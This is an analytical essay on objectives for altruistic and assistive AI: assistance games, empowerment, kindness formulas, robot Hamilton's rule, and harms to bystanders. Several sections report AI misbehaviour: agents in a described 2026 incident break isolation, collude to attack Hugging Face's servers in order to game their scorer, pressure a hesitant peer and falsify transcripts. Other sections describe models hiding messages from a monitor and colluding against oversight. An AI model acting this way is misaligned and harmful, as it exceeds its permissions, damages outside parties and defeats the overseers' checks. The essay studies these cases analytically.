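Suppose a household robot finds old letters on its owner's desk. It estimates a 70% chance that she wants them thrown away, in which case discarding them would benefit her by 10, and a 30% chance that she treasures them, in which case it would harm her by 20. Asking her would take time she values at 1.

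| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Throws the letters away | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Leaves them alone | 0 |
| Asks first, and throws them away only if she agrees | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |

The robot asks because it is uncertain, even though nobody gave it a rule about asking. It should let her switch it off for the same reason. If she reaches for the switch as it picks up the letters, that is evidence that she wants to keep them, so stopping is better for her than carrying on.

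This deference depends on the robot's doubt. Once it is more than 95% sure that she wants the letters gone, asking is no longer worth her time. Russell reports a proof that such a robot never leaves the human worse off on average, but the proof assumes that the robot's initial beliefs are suitable. If it started out certain that no one treasures old letters, nothing she did could teach it otherwise.

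The game also requires the robot to infer people's preferences from what they do. A robot that watched a man with heart disease light a cigarette would have to decide whether he prefers smoking or is addicted to it. Another problem Russell lists is that people's preferences change, and it might be easier for a machine to change what someone wants than to provide it. He thinks social media algorithms already do something similar when they make users' clicks more predictable.

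At first, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the human knows her own preferences. It also dropped the assumption that she acts perfectly rationally. In the larger games that the new method solved, the human chose actions that taught the robot what she wanted, and the robot interpreted them as lessons.

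*AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to a building task in the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a structure without being told what the structure is. The program predicts the player's goal and actions, then plans its own moves. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains language models to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Rating single answers makes a model less likely to ask questions, because a question often looks less helpful than a confident guess.

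### Widening another agent's choices

A machine might be able to help without knowing what anyone wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained artificial agents to give another agent, the "leader", as much choice as possible. They measured choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader can reach within *n* steps.
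- *Entropic choice* also takes account of how likely each state is. It is −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the leader will be in state *s* after *n* steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropic choice for a single step, which they calculate from how varied the leader's next action is likely to be.

If *C*(*s*ₜ) is any of these measures at time *t*, the helper maximises Σ γᵗ *C*(*s*ₜ).

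Suppose a woman can reach two rooms, and a robot opens a door to two more. Her discrete choice rises from 2 to 4. If she is equally likely to enter any room she can reach, her entropic choice rises from 1 bit to 2 bits. But if she goes to her own office 97% of the time and to each of the other rooms 1% of the time, her entropic choice is only about 0.24 bits, even with every door open. Entropic choice is therefore low for someone who knows where she wants to go.

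Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and others to defend using choice as a substitute for unknown goals. Under certain conditions, keeping more options open makes most possible goals easier to achieve. More options may still not help a particular person, who may have one of the other goals.

In one simulated world, the helper learned to stand on a switch that kept a door open, which let the leader reach an apple. In another, the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor. With some settings, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer choices inside, and this kept the leader from reaching the apple. In these small worlds, the problem was solved by making the helper look further ahead and give more weight to later choices.

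In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers. They did better than helpers that received the leader's own reward, perhaps because the measure of the leader's choice gave them feedback at every step, whereas captures were less frequent. Protecting the leader made the pursuers worse off, since they were rewarded for catching it, but the helpers' objective did not include the pursuers.

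### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future situation. Mathematically, it is the mutual information between the agent's actions *A* and the later state *S*, which is the amount that knowing the actions tells us about the state:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

*H*(*S*) is our uncertainty about the later state, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions.

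Suppose a woman in a lift is equally likely to press any of four buttons, each for a different floor. If the lift works, we begin with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up and have none once we know which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the lift is broken and stops at a random floor, knowing the button doesn't help us predict where she will end up, so her empowerment is 0. Her entropic choice is 2 bits in both cases, because she is equally likely to end up on any of the four floors. Empowerment is the better measure here, because she has no control over where the broken lift takes her.

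Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, defining it as the maximum mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), recent work on assistants instead uses the mutual information produced by the person's actual behaviour. A woman in a working lift who always presses the button for the third floor has 2 bits of empowerment under the original definition but 0 under the newer one, because her choice never varies.

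In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained an assistant to increase a simulated person's empowerment, and Vivek Myers and colleagues developed the approach further in 2024. Franzmeyer and colleagues object that calculating another agent's empowerment requires knowing which actions it can take and a simulator of its world. Treating control as the benefit also raises a moral objection. A patient recovering from surgery may want a nurse to make the small decisions for her, and a robot that kept asking her to choose would increase her control but make her day worse.

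Yang and colleagues note that this kind of assistant maximises only the user's empowerment, so a bystander's loss of control doesn't affect its score. They describe an alternative, which is to maximise

user's empowerment + λ × bystander's empowerment.

If λ is 0, the bystander counts for nothing, and if λ is 1, the two people count equally. The formula does not determine λ, so a designer must choose its value, which is a moral decision.

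### Kindness as the sum of everyone's reward

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, includes more people from the start. He defines kindness as an intrinsic motivation to maximise the rewards of all known individuals for all time. If *R*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s reward at time *t*, a kind machine maximises

Σⱼ E[Σ γᵗ *R*ⱼ(*t*)],

adding up the expected rewards of every person *j* whom it knows about.

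A machine cannot observe other people's rewards, so Hewson proposes to estimate them from its own. In a conversation, training would work as follows:

1. The model writes a reply to someone.
2. It predicts how that person will respond.
3. The training program swaps the names in the conversation, so that the model takes the other person's place.
4. The program estimates the reward the model would have received in that position, and uses this to reinforce the model's original reply.

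This amounts to doing for others what one would want for oneself, and it fails when they want something else. The father in Clavien and Chapuisat's example may be following this rule when he pays for law studies that his son does not want. Hewson accepts that people's wants will often differ from the model's, and he has not tested the method in experiments. He also notes that a model with this objective would follow users' instructions less closely and so would need new safeguards.

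His shorter paper, *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024), defines kindness towards just one person. It acknowledges that such a model might, at that person's request, harm an unseen third party. Adding up everyone's rewards only reduces this problem, because a large gain for one person can still outweigh another's loss. The sum also leaves out people the machine does not know about, including most people not yet born.

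### Hamilton's rule for teams of robots

Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, borrowed the biologists' condition for when costly help can spread. They replaced offspring with progress towards a goal. Robot *i* may act in a way that costs it *C*ᵢ if the benefit *B*ⱼ to robot *j* satisfies

*r*ᵢⱼ*B*ⱼ ≥ *C*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢⱼ = *w*ⱼ/*w*ᵢ.

The weights *w* represent the importance of each robot's task, so "relatedness" now means relative importance instead of shared genes.

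Suppose a cleaning robot meets a robot carrying medicine in a narrow hospital corridor. The cleaning task has a weight of 1 and the medicine a weight of 4. If the cleaner backs up, it loses 3 metres of progress and saves the other robot 1 metre. For the cleaner, *r* is 4, and since 4 × 1 is greater than 3, it gives way. For the medicine robot, *r* is ¼, so it would give up 3 metres only if that saved the cleaner at least 12.

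Relative importance, unlike genetic relatedness, can be greater than 1, which is why the cleaner gives up more than the other robot gains. Multiplying both sides of the rule by *w*ᵢ gives *w*ⱼ*B*ⱼ ≥ *w*ᵢ*C*ᵢ, so robots following the rule help whenever helping does not reduce the weighted total of their progress. Biologists use Hamilton's rule to help explain why a behaviour exists, whereas here the designers use it to instruct the robots.

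Butler and Egerstedt tested the rule in simulations. When two equally important robots had to exchange places, the rule prevented a deadlock. In a group of eight, they gave one robot's task a weight of 1,000,000, another's 1,000 and the rest 1. The other robots moved out of the way of the most important one. They also proved that, if every robot follows the rule and influence between robots is always mutual, any movement away from one goal is balanced by weighted progress towards others. In the proof, the weights are set in advance. A visitor walking down the hospital corridor has no assigned task, so the rule would not account for her unless a designer gave her a weight as well.

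### Three objectives and three choices

The table compares the proposals.

| Objective | Criterion it uses | Standard of benefit | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Expected benefit | The person's preferences, inferred from her behaviour | Everyone else, in the two-player version |
| Choice | Expected benefit | More options | Anyone whose options shrink as a result |
| Empowerment | Expected benefit | More control | Bystanders |
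| Kindness | Expected benefit, which Hewson presents as a motive | Rewards like the model's own | People the model does not know about |
| Hamilton's rule for robots | Benefit and cost | Progress towards assigned goals | Anyone without an assigned weight |

Who counts in a machine's objective can matter more than how the objective measures benefit. Suppose an assistant has to find its user a meeting room. It can take a room that another team needs (X), book a free but less convenient room (Y), or spend longer arranging an exchange that suits both teams (Z). Each number is what the user, the other team or the machine gains or loses.

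| Action | User | Outsider | Machine | User's gain | Human total | Half the human total plus the machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −12 | 0 | **10** | −2 | −1 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **3** |
| Z | 7 | 1 | −3 | 7 | **8** | 1 |

A machine that maximises the user's gain chooses X, although the other team loses more than the user gains. If it maximises the human total, it chooses Z. If it maximises its own score plus half the human total, it chooses Y. It would prefer Z to Y only if it gave the human total a weight of more than 1½.

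Russell argues that a machine loyal to its owner must also consider what other people prefer. In a passage from his book that the blog post *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes, he imagines a robot called Robbie who is completely loyal to his owner, Harriet. Even if the law could stop Robbie from stealing for her, he would still push into queues and find countless other legal ways to benefit her while making other people worse off. Taking other people into account requires a way to compare and add up different people's preferences, including those of people who want others to suffer. Russell counts this among the open problems.

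### What a machine could lose

If altruism requires a cost to the helper, only Z can be altruistic, because it is the only action that leaves the machine with a lower score. But whether the machine has really lost anything depends on what the 3 units are.

They might be *computing time*, which somebody has to pay for. If the user pays, his gain from Z falls from 7 to 4 and the human total from 8 to 5, so Y becomes the best action for the people involved. The user then bears the cost that had seemed to be the machine's. If the company that runs the machine pays, the loss falls on an outsider.

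They might instead be part of a *task score*. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment based on an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The simulated agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step, so it loses 0.1 points if it takes a ten-step detour to free someone trapped in a vat. It also receives a reward for improving the trapped person's situation and a penalty for needless damage.

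In a layout where rescue required a detour, the agent never freed the person when it maximised only its own task score. With all three parts of the reward, it freed them in 99.8% of episodes. The penalty for damage worked best when nobody was in danger. In one empty layout, it raised the share of vats left standing from 4% to over 99%. It did not help in the most complicated rescue, where 52% of vats were left standing with the penalty and 56% without it.

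The agent loses points on its own task by making the rescue, but its total reward increases. If we measure cost by total reward, the agent loses nothing by helping, just as a person who most prefers to help loses nothing if we measure cost by her preferences. We could say that the agent made a sacrifice only if its own task mattered to it in a way that the rest of the reward did not, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it did.

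The loss might also set back the machine's own goals, but Russell's machine has none. The separate destinations of Butler and Egerstedt's robots are assignments, and a robot that never arrives is not worse off in the way a disappointed traveller is. The comparison with a person's sacrifice is worth taking seriously only if a machine has a welfare of its own.

Russell thinks that if machines had experiences, we might have to abandon the whole project rather than make them suffer to keep them under control. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested designing them to be extremely happy whenever people's preferences are satisfied. Such machines would sacrifice nothing by serving us, but Russell still objected, because we would not accept a life of drugged and contented servitude for a human. His answer suggests that creating a helper can be unfair even if helping requires no sacrifice from it.

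### Whether training for helpfulness produces a motive

If training has rewarded a system for helping people and it now helps reliably, there are at least three possible explanations. It may aim at people's good for its own sake, which would be an altruistic motive. It may aim at high ratings and help only to get them, which would be an instrumental motive. Or it may behave helpfully without aiming at anything.

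We cannot tell from the history of rewards which description is right. On Piccinini and Schulz's account, even a desire that arose through reward can be an ultimate desire for another's good. Training by reward also does not imply that the system wants rewards. Russell points out that two common kinds of reinforcement-learning agent contain no representation of their objective. The reward determines how training changes them, but they cannot consider what the objective is or whether it is the right one. It would be misleading to say that such an agent helps people in order to be rewarded.

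A machine that plans its actions in an assistance game can more plausibly be said to have a motive. It represents what a person may want, predicts how each action would affect her, and chooses on that basis. It asks questions and keeps itself in working order only as means to increasing her reward. Her reward therefore plays the same role in its planning as an ultimate desire plays in a person's. If a desire is whatever plays this role, the machine has an altruistic desire. Those who think a desire also requires feeling or consciousness will say that the machine only resembles an altruist.

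Hewson worries that training on human ratings teaches models to appear kind without being motivated by kindness. A model that also had a drive to increase its own power might then help people while secretly pursuing control. He wants to replace this outward kindness with an intrinsic motivation. But in machine learning, an intrinsic reward is one the system's own program calculates, and it shapes behaviour through training just as an external reward does. Hewson's formula changes what training rewards, which may well make a model kinder, but the model could still help people only as a means to another goal, or with no motive at all.

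Changing the circumstances can rule out some explanations, as it does with people. In one of Tong and colleagues' layouts, the agent rewarded only for its own task freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes because the vat stood on its shortest route to the goal. The rescues were accidental, like the book left on the bus, though someone who saw only these episodes might have thought the agent cared. In the layouts where the person was out of the way, this agent made a rescue in fewer than 4% of episodes, whereas the agent with all three rewards almost always made one.

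That result shows that the second agent's behaviour depends on the person's situation, but a selfish motive could still explain it. The agent can become trapped in a vat itself, and it judges the other person's situation by the low value it has learned to give its own captivity. Perhaps it is only removing something that lowers its score. Researchers could test this by offering the agent an easy escape, as Batson's group did in the Elaine experiment. For example, they could let it give up a few points to stop observing the trapped person.

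Slote's test, stopping the rewards to see whether the help continues, would be less informative for a machine than for a person. A model will usually behave the same way after developers stop training it, whatever its motive, because nothing is changing it any longer.

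## People affected by an AI system that serves someone else

An AI system could aim to benefit its user for the user's own sake and still treat everyone else badly. A system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Serving a principal perfectly is at most altruism towards that principal. Suppose a scheduling assistant reserves the best meeting rooms for a manager every week. It has done its job, but the rest of the team can no longer find a room.

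People who act for others face the same conflict. A good estate agent gets the seller a high price, which the buyer has to pay. Most people accept this because the buyer can hire an agent too, and because the seller's agent is not allowed to lie. These safeguards may be weaker with AI assistants, since many of the people an assistant affects will not have their own or will not know that an assistant is involved. An assistant can also repeat a small imposition thousands of times. Russell's example is a robot that pushes into queues for its owner.

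An assistant that serves only its principal will often act just like one that cares about everyone. How much the difference matters depends on when and how often helping the principal makes outsiders worse off.

### Measuring a bystander's loss of control

Yang and colleagues study a setting with a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander whom the assistant does not serve. The assistant usually doesn't know what the bystander wants, so the researchers measure her empowerment, which is how much her actions influence her future situation.

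Suppose a bystander steps in one of four directions, each with equal probability. If every step takes her to a different square, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant leaves boxes on two of those squares, two of her four actions keep her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the assistant freezes her, all four actions have the same result, and her empowerment is zero.

To decide whether the assistant caused a loss, Yang and colleagues compare it with a reference assistant in the same surroundings, with the same user and bystander. They define bystander disempowerment as

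*D* = *J*(reference) − *J*(assistant),

where *J* is the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is greater than zero.

Older measures of an AI system's side effects are often based on which situations remain reachable, so they can miss a bystander's loss of control. If an assistant keeps the only key to a room but happens to open the door several times a day, the bystander can still get in, but whether she does now depends on the assistant rather than on her own actions.

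Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's, counting later effects as well. The bystander must lose overall if

*ηδ* > *ε*.

Here *η* is how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, *δ* is the least the bystander loses each time, and *ε* is the most she could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If the assistant takes five extra trade-off actions and she loses at least 2 units each time, she loses at least 10 in total. If she gains at most 6 from the other differences in its behaviour, she ends up at least 4 units worse off.

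The theorem is little more than a statement that the bystander loses overall if her losses outweigh her gains. It does show that disempowerment depends on how often an assistant takes harmful opportunities, as well as on whether they exist. The inequality doesn't include the size of the user's gain, so an assistant could harm a bystander greatly for very small gains to its user.

### Experiments in small grid worlds

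To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues simulated a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant learned to help the user either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. For comparison, another assistant acted at random.

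The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
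| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant helping with an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The empowerment measure is already calculated as if the bystander moves at random, so an assistant maximising it gains less by freezing the bystander.

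In other layouts, the bystander lost control in less obvious ways. One assistant could push boxes but not pull them back. It pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another rearranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood inside it.

These percentages don't measure how much bystanders lost, because any fall in empowerment counts as disempowerment. An assistant whose side effects were as likely to help a bystander as to hurt her would disempower her in about half of the layouts, and several of the figures are close to that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that helping one person usually disempowers another. Most strikingly, the same ability to freeze people led to disempowerment in 27% of layouts with one objective and 96% with the other.

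Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on what it is compared with. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could move any box learned to leave this one in place, since freeing the bystander never helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box, so leaving it counts as disempowerment by that comparison, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. Leaving the box resembles the farmer lending her pump to one neighbour and not another, whereas freezing the bystander resembles flooding someone's field. A measure that treats both cases alike will not satisfy people who think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help.

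### An assistant that counts both people

Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, so these layouts seem especially prone to conflict.

In those 106 layouts, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached his less often. In the one layout that the researchers describe in detail, considering the bystander reduced the help that the user received, but he still did better than with a random assistant.

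The trial gave both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no established way to decide whom the assistant should favour. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take, which may be unrealistic outside a small grid. The simulated bystander never adapted to the assistant, but a real colleague who kept losing meeting rooms might complain or start booking them months ahead.

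### Exclusion and collusion

An assistant can also harm outsiders by cooperating with other AI systems. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made an early case for building machines that cooperate well, but warned of two dangers. Exclusion is cooperation that harms those outside the group, as when criminals use reputation systems on hidden online markets to find reliable partners. Collusion is cooperation that undermines useful competition, as when sellers agree on high prices or students share answers in an exam.

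Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to be good overall, because cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while any harm to the people it excludes is indirect. But an indirect harm can still be larger than the direct benefit, as it was for the farmer downstream of the ditch.

They also argue that better skills at threatening people largely cancel out when everyone acquires them, just as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched, while skills at cooperating add up. This argument depends on the skills being widely shared. Animals and future people cannot bargain with anyone, so they would remain excluded even if every living person had a cooperative machine.

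Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones, as tribes gave way to cities and then to states. But a group can also grow by defeating its neighbours. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the groups with the most parochial altruists spread by winning wars and replacing the losers. The success of a cooperative group is therefore weak evidence that outsiders benefited from it. Dafoe and colleagues themselves regard it as an open question when more cooperation improves welfare.

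In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "AI collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They note that collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Simple pricing programs may just learn that high prices are profitable as long as their rivals also keep prices high. It may then be hard to say that the programs intend to collude, and existing law may not cover what they do.

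Something like this seems to have happened at German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found that adoption increased margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Better software might raise a station's profits without collusion, for instance by predicting demand more accurately, but this less easily explains why margins rose so much more where two stations competed only with each other.

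If the margin was originally 10 cents a litre, a 28% increase would cost a motorist €1.40 on a 50-litre tank. Few motorists would notice or complain, but the total across all motorists could be large.

Collusion is harder to stop when the systems can hide it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one language model tried to pass a secret to another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4, without special training, passed the secret undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now far from the most capable, so these figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

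Secret messages matter for safety because many proposals for controlling AI systems use one model to check another. If the two collude, the people who rely on the check are the outsiders. Cassel and colleagues point out that models' concern for each other could contribute to collusion. A model that believed surveillance or shutdown would harm another model might try to protect it from both. They add that nobody has yet shown that such concern is connected to collusion in current models. If it were, a model's altruism towards other models could make it more dangerous to people, as a raider's devotion to his comrades makes him more dangerous to villagers.

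AI systems can also harm outsiders without cooperating at all. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to dine, even though every system has successfully pursued its objective. Each diner is served by one reservation system but is an outsider to the others, and together the systems leave many users worse off than if nobody had used one.

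### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents helped one another in ways that harmed an outside company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

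Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They looked for a general way to deceive the program that would score their work, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They divided the work, and some risked their own scores in experiments that would help the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent argued that another's sacrifice could "save hundreds".

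The helpers seem to have given something up, but it is hard to judge how much. A successful method of cheating would have benefited most of the agents, including many of the helpers, so the cooperation was partly for mutual benefit. METR also found that agents sometimes volunteered for the risky experiments when they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they should not have seen. If they had little chance of passing anyway, they gave up less than it seems.

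The other agents did not actually benefit from the help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The help therefore fails any definition of altruism that requires an actual benefit, though it might meet one that requires only an intended benefit.

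The intrusion harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal messaging. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

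Some agents did consider the outsider. Axios describes one that refused to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access the group had gained. Another recognised that the attack was outside its assignment, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. In an example from OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. As in the experiments on people who lie together, a partner's conduct seems to have weakened restraint.

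These quotations are better evidence of what influenced the agents than of what they ultimately wanted. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much for its small team to read, so it relied heavily on AI systems, which it warns were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale.

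OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a by-product of training. It trains some models to work in teams on a shared task, and the agents seem to have extended this behaviour to agents that had different tasks and that they were not supposed to contact. If so, the incident is an example of the exclusion Dafoe and colleagues described, because training that made agents better teammates also helped them cooperate against an outsider.

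### Limits on harm

One way to protect outsiders is to limit how much an assistant may harm them. In the grid-world experiments, an assistant could maximise the user's empowerment provided that *D*, the bystander's loss, never exceeds some number *k*.

A limit of zero harm would rule out almost all help, and any higher limit requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. The rule also needs a baseline for measuring harm. Leaving the bystander trapped in the corner might break the rule if the baseline is a random assistant, but would not if the baseline is no assistant.

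Even a well-chosen limit may protect the wrong thing, because the assistant does not know what outsiders care about. For example, a colleague may not mind losing access to a corridor, which would lower her empowerment, but may object strongly to an assistant reading her calendar, which might not lower it.

Limits on an assistant can also conflict with loyalty to its user. A user who wants the best restaurant table may prefer an assistant that will make phantom bookings, so a company whose assistant refuses to make them could lose customers. Developers therefore have less reason to adopt strict limits voluntarily than they would if the same limits applied to all their competitors.

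The Hugging Face incident shows that a limit is not enough if agents can recognise it and cross it anyway. OpenAI responded partly by isolating its agents more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and monitoring their reasoning more closely. Such barriers have the advantage of not depending on an agent's concern for outsiders, which is hard to verify. They are less useful for an assistant that books restaurants or sets petrol prices, because it has to affect other people to do its job.

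### Weights for outsiders' interests

Instead of setting a fixed limit, a designer can give outsiders' interests a weight, as in the trial of the joint objective. An assistant may then impose a small loss on an outsider for a large gain to its user, but not a large loss for a small gain.

Suppose an action would benefit the user by 10 units and cost each of 20 outsiders 1 unit. If each outsider's loss has a weight of *λ*, the assistant will act only if

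10 − 20*λ* > 0,

which means that *λ* must be less than ½. With only one outsider, it would act for any *λ* below 10. The same weight can therefore make an assistant quite bold in an empty building and very cautious in a crowded station. A consequentialist would approve, since more people stand to lose in the station. The user might object that he did not pay for an assistant that stops helping him whenever other people are around.

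A user would probably choose a weight close to zero, and the outsiders might want at least 1. The company that makes the assistant is hardly neutral, since the user is its customer. A public authority could set a minimum, but it would have to decide which beings have moral standing and how much each counts. The assistant must also estimate the gains and losses before it can apply the weights. If it estimates its user's gains from years of conversation but guesses at a stranger's losses, the result may favour the user even when the weights are equal.

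It can be acceptable for an AI system to favour whoever it serves. A patient's assistant should surely put more effort into finding treatment for her than for a stranger. This justifies giving more weight to her benefits than to strangers' benefits, but it does not show that the assistant may impose losses on strangers whenever she gains more than they lose. A designer who shares this view could give extra weight to the patient's benefits and also limit the harm the assistant may do to others.

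### Compensation for those who lose

Compensation would let an assistant keep helping its user as long as someone repaid the people harmed by that help. If the payment has to come out of the user's gains, it also discourages help that harms outsiders more than it benefits the user.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested payments between AI agents in several games. In one, two players receive 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, and the six language models in the study consistently defected when they played the game once.

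The researchers then let the models agree on contracts that moved points between players depending on what each did. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2 points, for example, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts were among the most effective ways of getting capable models to cooperate.

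These payments pass only between the players, so they don't benefit anyone else. Suppose the players are two shops, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. Without the contract, the shops compete and earn 2 points between them. The contract solves their problem by helping them collude, so they earn 4 points between them while their customers lose a total of 5.

If the contract also required the shops to repay their customers' loss, high prices would leave the shops with 4 − 5 = −1, and they would do better to compete. But somebody would have to represent the customers when the contract was written, work out what they had lost and make sure they were paid. This would be difficult to arrange for motorists who each lose €1.40 and do not know it.

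Hugging Face was easier to identify as a victim, but the agents that attacked it had no money. Any payment would have to come from a person or company, and The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability. An assistant also needs its user's permission to repay outsiders from the user's account. If the user refuses, a loyal assistant cannot compensate anyone and must either give up the plan or leave the outsiders with the loss. Even with compensation, an outsider may have preferred to keep what she had, as with the flooded field.

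### Representation of those affected

Outsiders could also have a say before the system acts. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement lasts only if people regard it as legitimate, and that legitimacy erodes when those affected have no meaningful control over the decisions that shape their lives. People who feel excluded may resist the arrangement or work around it. A team that helped write the scheduling assistant's rules would have less reason to fill the calendar with false meetings.

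One way to represent people would be to give everyone an assistant, but this may not be enough. In the restaurant example, every diner had a loyal representative and many still went hungry. The representatives also need a way to reach an agreement.

Tewolde and colleagues tested one, a mediator to whom players can hand over their decisions, and found it about as promising as contracts. The players know the mediator's plan in advance. In the two-player game, for example, it could cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player who does so alone, so nobody risks being exploited by trusting it. A mediator for restaurant bookings could refuse to make phantom reservations for any of its users, but people who do not use it would still have no say.

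Representing the people affected also takes time. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system within days, while laws and institutions may take months or years to respond. A committee of residents could agree on rules for a delivery robot, but it could not vote on every turn the robot makes. The rules would have to be general, and they would again have to specify limits or weights.

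Those most affected may be unable to take part. Someone else has to speak for animals and future people, and may misjudge what is good for them. Choosing a representative can be as contentious as choosing the weights. A company that appoints the outsiders' representative can pick one who rarely objects, while a representative with a veto could stop the assistant from giving its user help that would barely harm outsiders.
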